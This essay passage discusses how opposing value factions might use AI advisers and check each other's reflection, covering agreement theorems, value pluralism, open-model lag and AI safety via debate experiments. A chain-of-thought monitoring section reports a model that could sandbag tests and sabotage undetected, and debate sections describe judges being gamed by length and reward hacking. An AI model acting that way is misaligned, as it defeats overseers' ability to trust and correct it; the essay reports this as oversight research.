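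Agreement can also count against both factions. The advisers might conclude that neither pleasure nor achievement matters for its own sake, and that what matters is whether people get the lives they care about. Suppose the observer began with 45 per cent confidence in each faction's view and 10 per cent in this third one, and thinks such agreement is six times as likely if the third view is correct as if either of the others is. (The numbers are invented.) She should then be 40 per cent confident in the third view and 30 per cent in each of the others. Miriam's and Tom's views are still equally likely, but the third is now more likely than either. A faction that had planned to rebuild the world around its values would have less justification for doing so than before it consulted the advisers.

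If the open-ended advisers disagree, the factions may discover what they disagree about. The advisers might accept all the same facts and arguments and differ only over how much a reaction to a story, such as the one about the man surrounded by actors, should count against a simple theory. Miriam could no longer say that Tom would agree with her if he were cleverer or better informed, because his adviser is both and still disagrees with her. Tom could no longer say this about Miriam either. Both should probably become less confident, and the observer still can't choose between them. But if the disagreement turns out to depend on an error, such as one adviser's misreading of a study, and that adviser corrects itself when shown the error, the advisers will then agree.

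The last case is the hardest to classify as symmetric or asymmetric. The pleasure faction owns a much stronger adviser than anyone else and keeps it private. The adviser endorses hedonism. Suppose both factions think it had a 90 per cent chance of doing so if hedonism is correct. Tom knows that nobody trained it to give this answer, so he puts the chance at only 20 per cent if hedonism is wrong. Miriam can't check how he trained it, so she puts that chance at 80 per cent. If both had started at even odds, he would become 82 per cent confident in hedonism and she would become 53 per cent confident.

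Tom and Miriam may both be reasoning well. Tom has excellent private evidence and almost no public evidence, like van Inwagen with his incommunicable insight, and a neutral observer is in Miriam's position. If Tom's adviser had a record of superb mathematics, that would help Miriam only a little, because skill in mathematics doesn't show good judgment about values. But if it produced an argument short enough for her weaker adviser to follow, she could judge the argument without trusting Tom's adviser.

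### Whether honest advisers would have to agree

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out lasting disagreement between advisers that are honest and reason well. Suppose two people have the same *prior*, meaning the probabilities they assign before they have any evidence. They then gather different evidence and reach new probabilities for some event. Aumann proved that these new probabilities must be equal if they are *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This holds even if the two people have completely different evidence and never describe it to each other.

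For example, Miriam and Tom have a friend in hospital. She will recover if both her scan and her blood test are good, and won't if both are bad. If only the scan is good, her chance of recovery is two in three, and if only the blood test is good, it is one in three. Miriam and Tom both know this, and they know that each result was equally likely to be good or bad. Miriam has seen the scan, which is good. Tom has seen the blood test, which is bad.

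| | Miriam's estimate | Tom's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 83% | 33% |
| After Miriam announces 83% | 83% | 67% |
| After Tom announces 67% | 67% | 67% |

Miriam starts at 83 per cent because she averages 100 per cent and 67 per cent, the two chances still open to her. Tom averages 67 per cent and zero. When she announces her figure, he can tell that the scan was good, because a bad scan would have made her say 17 per cent. When he then says 67 per cent, she can tell that the blood test was bad. They both end up at 67 per cent, which is the right answer given everything the two of them know, and not the midpoint between their first estimates.

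The example's arithmetic comes from the computer scientist Aaronson. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that such conversations needn't be absurdly long. Two people who want to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. A thousand messages are enough to get within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten. This limit exists because each message sent during a serious disagreement noticeably moves someone's estimate, and an estimate that must stay between 0 and 100 per cent can't keep making unpredictable jumps forever.

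AI advisers could exchange a thousand messages within an hour, but working out what each message implies is harder. Aaronson found a way for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate the ideal conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within the same 10 points (ε = 0.1) nine times out of ten (δ = 0.1), that expression equals a billion. He called this impractical, though he expected others to improve on it.

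The form of the messages also matters, since advisers might exchange recommendations, such as "build the observatory" or "build the bliss clinic", rather than probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when two parties exchange their views about the best action, they can need arbitrarily long conversations to agree, even in simple games.

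Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a door opens only if two coins match, and Miriam and Tom have each seen one coin. Both say there is a 50 per cent chance that the door will open. They agree at once and learn nothing, although together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that people who follow such a procedure also become accurate, but only if, roughly, each person's evidence is less useful to someone who already has the other's. The coins don't meet this condition, because each is useless without the other. Two advisers who each have half of the argument for a value could similarly agree that it doesn't matter.

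### Why the theorem says less about values

Aumann's theorem concerns the probability that a claim is true. A moral realist can apply it to the claim that only pleasure matters. If values are instead what people want on reflection, two advisers could agree on the probability of every claim and still want different futures.

Even for a realist, the theorem depends heavily on the shared prior. If Tom in the hospital example instead thought the blood test mattered twice as much as the scan, he and Miriam could tell each other both results and still disagree. She would say 67 per cent and he would say 33, with no more evidence to share. The dispute between the factions looks more like this than like the original example, since they already have the same facts and disagree about how to weigh them.

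Ideal reasoners also differ from opponents in what they expect of each other. Aaronson describes a conversation in which Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent and Alice puts it at 90. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90 on average after hearing her figure, though he might move to 85 or 95. If Miriam's adviser announces that it is 90 per cent confident in the value of friendship and expects Tom's adviser to stay at 5, it already believes that one of the conditions doesn't hold.

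In practice it might doubt that Tom's adviser is honest. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson draw a similar conclusion about people in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which uses results like Aumann's to ask whether people who disagree are usually seeking the truth. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to an adviser that flatters Tom or works for a faction determined to win.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that differing priors need to be justified. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe really was more likely, and that his colleague's prior isn't linked to the truth in this way. If he thinks chance could just as easily have swapped their priors, he can't consistently keep his own. In Hanson's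 everyday example, you inherit a gene for optimism and your sister doesn't, but you have no reason to think you got it because the world is a cheerful place.

This is uncomfortable for Miriam and Tom, who probably owe some of their values to their parents, but it would be even harder for AI advisers to avoid, because a developer may have records of how it trained them, while people can argue for years about where their convictions came from. If somebody tossed a coin to decide which of two copies of a model to train as a hedonist, neither copy could believe that the toss had made its own values more likely to be right. On Hanson's argument, they should stop treating the resulting difference as a reason to disagree.

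That wouldn't tell them what to believe instead. Hanson shows that reasoners who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior, but not which prior it should be. His argument also assumes that a reasoner's prior should fit her beliefs about how she came to have it, and he acknowledges that some economists don't accept the case for common priors. The argument applies only to beliefs. Tom may prefer blue to green because of a gene, and he needn't give up the preference when he finds out, because there is no truth about which colour is better. So whether the advisers' origins should make them doubt their values depends on whether values are more like beliefs about the size of the universe or more like a favourite colour.

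### Advisers who won't ask the question

An optimist could argue that none of this matters because much better reasoners will solve ethics. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy at all. If so, a few thousand years of disagreement is weak evidence of what a capable AI could achieve. Advisers could at least remove the disagreements that come from factual mistakes or bad logic.

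But Forethought thinks many people won't ask for this kind of help. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. People might do the same with AI, or let an adviser question everything except a few beliefs, such as a religion or the overriding importance of biological humans. They could also choose advisers with different training and personalities, which might lead people who began with similar views to diverge.

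Others might hear an open-ended adviser's advice and not act on it. Forethought gives the example of a man who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he could no longer justify putting her interests above a stranger's. Some advice may also be impossible to convey in time. An argument that would persuade Tom after a million years of thought might mean as little to him today as online privacy would have meant to a Sumerian priest. And someone who only wants more for himself would have no reason to act on a discovery about what is good for everyone.

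These are guesses about human behaviour, as Forethought's wording makes clear, but the factions do have a reason to avoid open-ended advice. Suppose Tom lets his adviser question hedonism while Miriam forbids hers to question achievement. The advisers can then agree only if Tom's adviser concedes. Tom has taken all the risk, so he would be sensible to wait until Miriam takes some too. Miriam may reason the same way, in which case both factions will spend their money on advisers that defend what they already believe.

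Someone with a strong case may still refuse to ask. Miriam had a respectable reason for staying out of the bliss machine, and she might have the same reason to avoid an extremely persuasive adviser. But an observer can't count a value as having survived questions that nobody asked about it.

### If truths about value don't fit together

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) gives a reason to doubt the hopeful view's assumption that a better reasoner will get further with values, as it would with chemistry. Queloz begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things are all connected while lies don't fit in. This seems right in geography, where a model can infer that Prague is east of Paris from the fact that Paris is west of Prague, even if nobody ever wrote it down. A detective relies on the same connections between truths when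 she catches a liar whose story conflicts with the train timetable. A model could in principle use them to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text.

*Value pluralists* such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams think that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking can settle the conflicts. A doctor may believe both that she ought to tell a dying man the truth and that she ought to spare him. If two maps put Prague in different places, at least one map is wrong, but on the pluralist view the doctor needn't be wrong about either duty. Whichever she acts on, she may regret failing the other. An adviser that treated the conflict as a mistake and removed one of the duties would make its account of what matters simpler but less accurate.

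Queloz concludes that it will be harder for AI to go beyond its training text in ethics than in geography, to the extent that the pluralists are right. He discusses Kaleido, a model designed to acknowledge conflicts between values. It lists the values that bear on a situation and scores their relevance. But its makers generated its training examples with GPT-4, so the scores mainly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention each value. Even if a model perfectly predicted which considerations a person would find relevant, she would still have to decide which is most important to her here and now. For example, someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can have a complete list of the advantages of each and still need to decide which advantages matter more to her.

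If Queloz is right, a stronger adviser helps a faction less in a dispute about values than in one about facts. Disagreement between advisers would also be easier to understand, because both could describe the goods at stake correctly and still recommend different futures.

Tom can reply that he denies pluralism, the view that many things are valuable for their own sake. If only pleasure is, truths about value may be as orderly as truths about geography, and a good adviser could infer a great deal from that one premise. Queloz only claims that his conclusion holds if pluralism is true, so he doesn't have to prove pluralism. But the factions can't use his argument as a neutral reason to expect little from their advisers, because they would first have to settle whether pluralism is true, which is part of their dispute.

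His point about personal judgment also applies more easily to one person's career than to a future that two factions have to share. Miriam can decide what matters most in her own life, but when she decides what matters most in Tom's, he can ask for a better reason than that she decided it.

Queloz's article led to a disagreement about what sort of adviser people should want. In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) argued that the fact that practical decisions are personal is a reason to prefer general advisers to ones fitted to each user. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) developed her argument and concluded that both kinds have fundamental limits. A general adviser would have one clear advantage for the factions, because Miriam and Tom could ask it the same questions and compare its answers, whereas an adviser fitted to Tom's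 values may do little more than repeat them.

### How equal access is now

Factions that wanted equal advisers today would probably look first at *open-weight* models, which developers release for anyone to download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. The lag had been around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

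The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's general figure of four months were understated by as much, the true lag would be nearly eight months. The comparison may also overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

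Whether a delay of four or eight months matters depends on how quickly a faction could act. Tom can wait until summer for a model as good as Miriam's if the factions plan to reflect for fifty years, but not if she could use hers to settle the future by spring. Open models also let Tom run exactly the same model that Miriam used and see whether it gives him the same answer, an advantage the index doesn't measure. With a closed model, he has to rely on the company that runs it, which could change the model or refuse to serve him.

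These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch's table also lists an AI system for mathematics from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no overall score. Developers can use their own systems before releasing them, and they may never release some. If the pleasure faction included the staff of a leading developer, it could have a much stronger adviser than the achievement faction, and Miriam might not know that the adviser existed.

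## Ways for opponents to check each other's reflection

If Tom's faction owns an adviser that Miriam has never heard of, she has little reason to believe what he says it concluded. Tom has a similar problem with Miriam's notebooks, since she wrote them herself. Each could make a reflection easier for the other to check in several ways. Each measure helps with one or more of the four conditions for public evidence (inspection, repetition, risk and relevance), but leaves some doubts.

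### Fixing the test in advance

Tom might suspect that Miriam decided what counted as success after she saw the results. Suppose her faction puts twenty groups of people through slightly different exercises, and each exercise has a 5 per cent chance of favouring achievement through luck alone. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will, and she could publish only that one. She can remove this suspicion if, before the exercises begin, she writes down the procedure, the number of groups and the results that would count against her, and leaves the document with someone Tom trusts. She also has to publish every run.

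*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reports a small experiment that shows how much an early commitment can matter. Two programs looked at a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing four of its pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. One argued for the correct digit and the other tried to make the judge pick a wrong one. The program arguing for the correct digit won 60 per cent of the time when its opponent could change its false answer during the debate, and 85 per cent when the opponent had to name that answer at the start.

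Committing to a procedure in advance doesn't make it a good one. Miriam could announce that she will consult a horoscope, say which signs would count against her, and keep her word.

### Starting from the other side

Tom may also think that people value friendship at the end of Miriam's exercise because they valued it at the beginning. She can answer this by repeating the exercise with convinced hedonists. But if many of them changed their minds, human nature or something in the exercise might still explain the change.

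It would be easier to tell an AI model to be a hedonist and let it reflect, but the model might just play the part. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about a scientific topic, then showed them a debate on a related question. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 4 to 20 per cent.

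The factions could also exchange advisers, so that Miriam questions the one Tom's faction built and he questions the one hers built. Neither would then have to worry that the other had heard only flattery, but Miriam might fear that Tom's faction had built its adviser to convert her. If the factions finished both advisers and then tossed a coin to decide who got which, neither could be sure that an adviser built to flatter its own members would go to them. Either could still build an adviser that pressed its values on everybody.

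An adviser may also argue less well for its new client. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate those questions before another model. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. If Tom's adviser spoke for Miriam and lost, she could reasonably blame the adviser.

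The factions could instead build one adviser together, with each side choosing half the staff and reading all the training material. Neither could then easily accuse the other of rigging it. But any mistake both sides made would go into the adviser, with no second adviser to catch it.

### Letting the advisers argue

If Miriam publishes her adviser's reasoning, Tom can contest each step, but there may be thousands of steps and he may not understand many of them. Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* for cases like this. Two equally capable AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

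"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska, and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every beach and air fare, because the two systems have narrowed the decision to whether he can get his passport in time.

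For example, suppose one system claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but the system must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The system then has to divide that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

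In theory, a judge who can make only quick checks could use debates between perfect players to settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class containing every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly and human judges aren't algorithms. They also warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute. Two copies of the same model would be well matched, so the factions should have those debate instead of pitting Tom's secret adviser against Miriam's public one.

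### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime example, the opponent always knows which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that an opponent often doesn't know where the mistake is. A dishonest debater can make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose Tom's adviser defends hedonism in a thousand steps, and Miriam's adviser is sure that one of them is wrong but can't say which. The judge can't tell this apart from a case where the argument is correct and the opponent won't admit defeat.

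Writing out all their reasoning may not help opponents check each other's reflection. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument short enough for an AI to check can become impossibly long when put in a form that people can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with hidden flaws. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two debate that smaller claim. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so an argument with a hidden flaw fails where it might have succeeded under the old rules.

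The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. If an argument needs a hundred independent steps to be true, it is about 90 per cent likely to hold when each step is 99.9 per cent likely, but only 37 per cent likely when each is 99 per cent likely. Hardly anyone could tell 99.9 per cent confidence from 99 per cent for a claim about friendship. The judge will reject a correct conclusion if the only arguments for it are unstable. Long philosophical arguments are often unstable, so Tom and Miriam might lose some good ones.

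The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error. They could do this because the proof was public.

### How well judges do

The recent experiments with human judges used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, selecting participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer, whether or not that answer was right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views and half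 were sceptics, and together they completed 448 sessions of each kind with GPT-4o.

| Judges | What they used | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | One adviser | 63% | 56% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Debate | 62% | 69% |
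| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | One adviser | 59% | 64% |

Debate helped both of Rahman's camps by about the same amount, which is encouraging for factions that start far apart. But about half of the rise in accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent could have come from guessing. Every question had two possible answers, so people who lost confidence in a false belief and began to guess would have been right about 50 per cent of the time.

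The results for single advisers should worry any faction that consults only its own adviser. When Rahman's judges began with the right answer and met an adviser who argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent were still right at the end. Voting seems to help. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read debates, accuracy rose from 43 to 63 per cent. Letting judges discuss the question with each other after the debate added nothing.

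Style can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it accused the right person. The researchers kept only versions that changed at least one AI judge's mind, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also couldn't show that any one of the four devices worked by itself.

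AI judges have done well less consistently than human judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but the accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A critic helped the judge in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

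In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by debate on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 73 to 75 per cent. But in early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also kept it from explaining difficult points fully.

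Older results were mixed too. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues recount that in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. A study by Kenton and others that year found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. Tom and Miriam's situation is closer to the second case, since neither is hiding a text about friendship.

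### From known answers to values

Kenton and colleagues list value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate. They studied mathematics because they could check the answers, but nobody can say whether a debate about values would move Tom and Miriam towards the truth or only towards the adviser who argued better.

Debates may also end differently. The argument about primes ends with a number that anyone can test. An argument about the man surrounded by actors might begin with human psychology and the meaning of "friend", but it will probably end with Tom and Miriam's original question, whether his life is worse than it would be with real friends.

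Carro and colleagues' 2025 study used subjective questions, so they couldn't measure accuracy. Instead, they measured how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same verdict on a question when the debaters or their arguments changed. The verdict stayed the same in about 78 to 86 per cent of repeats, depending on the format. The researchers suspect that the judge's earlier opinions played a large part, but a stable verdict might also mean that one side had the better case. Without an answer key, they can't tell these explanations apart.

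Elasky and colleagues' condition is also hard to apply here, since nobody can tell whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising correct values. Irving and colleagues saw part of this problem in 2018, when they asked whether debate could persuade people to give up mistaken moral feelings. They suggested testing debate on subjects where people are known to be biased, to see whether longer debates reduced the bias.

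Some of debate's success should still carry over to disputes about value. Much of the dispute between the factions depends on claims that people can check, such as whether pity for the deceived man disappears when nobody can imagine him finding out. Debate could catch mistakes in these claims and invalid steps in either side's argument, even if the judge's final verdict about value carried no special weight.

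### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Modern models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If Tom publishes his adviser's chain of thought, Miriam can look for signs that the adviser favoured hedonism from the start. But the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

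OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra suggests that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a weaker check. Compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told it to avoid detection. Even so, the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

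The reasoning of future models may be harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's design, a *looped Transformer*, because other companies might copy it and develop it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

How much this matters depends on what the factions want to use from the reflection. Tom can judge an argument for friendship on its merits, regardless of how Miriam's adviser came up with it. But if she says that her adviser began as a hedonist and changed its mind *because of* the argument, she is making a claim about the adviser, and the chain of thought is only the adviser's own account of what happened. Tom could test the claim by running the reflection again a hundred times without that argument. If the adviser changed its mind as often as it does with the argument, the argument wasn't the reason.

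Auditors could also look inside the adviser. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of debate in which each system can question earlier copies of its opponent and use tools to inspect the opponent's internal workings. With present tools, examining how the faction trained the adviser would probably be easier. Miriam's auditors could read the instructions, look through the answers that its trainers rewarded and repeat part of the training. They would look for evidence that somebody had rewarded hedonism or discarded versions that doubted it. A clean record would remove much of her suspicion of cheating. It wouldn't rule out an unnoticed influence from the trillions of words of training text, and it couldn't show that the training had produced good judgment about values.

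### A protocol for the two factions

Suppose the factions decide to test the claim that a life with real friends can be better than an equally pleasant life without them. Miriam accepts it, and Tom has to reject it if only pleasure matters. They agree on the following plan.

1. Each faction writes its own rules for reflection. Miriam's tell people to take their reactions to cases seriously. Tom's tell them to prefer simple theories and to distrust any reaction that evolution would explain equally well if it were mistaken.
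2. They recruit 200 convinced hedonists and 200 people who share Miriam's view, and record everyone's opinions in secret. Half of each group follow Tom's rules and half follow Miriam's, so there are four groups of 100.
3. For a year, everyone reads debates between two copies of a model whose training both factions have inspected. The copies swap sides at random, make their statements simultaneously (because Carro and colleagues' 2025 judge tended to favour whoever spoke second) and use no more than 150 words a turn. Each participant sees the cases in a different order.
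4. Six months later, an interviewer who doesn't know anyone's group asks about the claim again, using cases that never came up in the debates. People who dropped out still count.
5. Each faction may repeat the whole exercise with participants it recruits itself. Everyone publishes every result.

Before they begin, they also agree what the possible results would mean.

| Result | Whom it counts against |
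|---|---|
| Under Tom's rules, at least 50 of the 100 hedonists come to accept the claim, and no more than 20 of Miriam's supporters give it up | The pleasure faction |
| Under Miriam's rules, at least 50 of her 100 supporters give up the claim, and no more than 20 hedonists come to accept it | The achievement faction |
| Most people accept the claim under Miriam's rules and reject it under Tom's | Neither, since the rules decide the answer |
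| Most people keep the view they started with | Neither, though both have less reason to hope for agreement |

A faction loses only if people who reflect under the rules it wrote abandon its view. If both of the first two results occurred, both factions would have lost, and each should worry about its rules as well as its values.

The factions also have to write down in advance how likely they think each result is. Otherwise, if half the hedonists changed sides, Tom could say he had always expected human nature to have that effect. Suppose he says that the first result has a 10 per cent chance if he is right about the claim and a 50 per cent chance if Miriam is, and Miriam and the observer accept his figures. If it happens, an observer who began at even odds should become 83 per cent confident that Miriam is right about the claim. If it doesn't, the observer should drop to 36 per cent. Tom's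 10 per cent already allows for what he knows about human nature, so he can't later use the same knowledge to explain the result away.

He might instead say that the result is 50 per cent likely whether or not his claim is true. Then it couldn't count as evidence against him by his own standards, and the factions would know this before spending a year on the exercise. They could look for a result they predicted differently. If they couldn't find one, the exercise wouldn't test the claim.

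### Who chooses the procedure

A critic could object that the factions have already taken sides by agreeing to reflect in this way. Debates in short written statements favour values that people can defend in words. A monk who believes that people discover what matters through years of silence would expect the participants to miss it. Somebody also has to decide how long they reflect, which cases they consider and whether non-human minds should take part. Each decision depends partly on a view about how people come to know what is valuable, and people with different values often disagree about that too.

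The critic is probably right that no procedure is neutral between all possible values. But the factions only need one that they both accept, and their reasons can differ. Tom may accept the protocol because he thinks hedonists will stay hedonists under his rules, while Miriam may accept it because she thinks many won't. They can start with steps neither objects to, such as recording everyone's first opinions. Where they can't agree on a rule, they can sometimes try both versions, as they do with the rules for reflection.

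Their agreement doesn't bind the monk, who had no part in it. Such agreement also won't always be possible. Tom might insist that some participants spend a month in the bliss machine. Miriam could let him add such a group, but they would still disagree about whether its converts were better informed or merely addicted, so the result wouldn't give either a reason to change sides.
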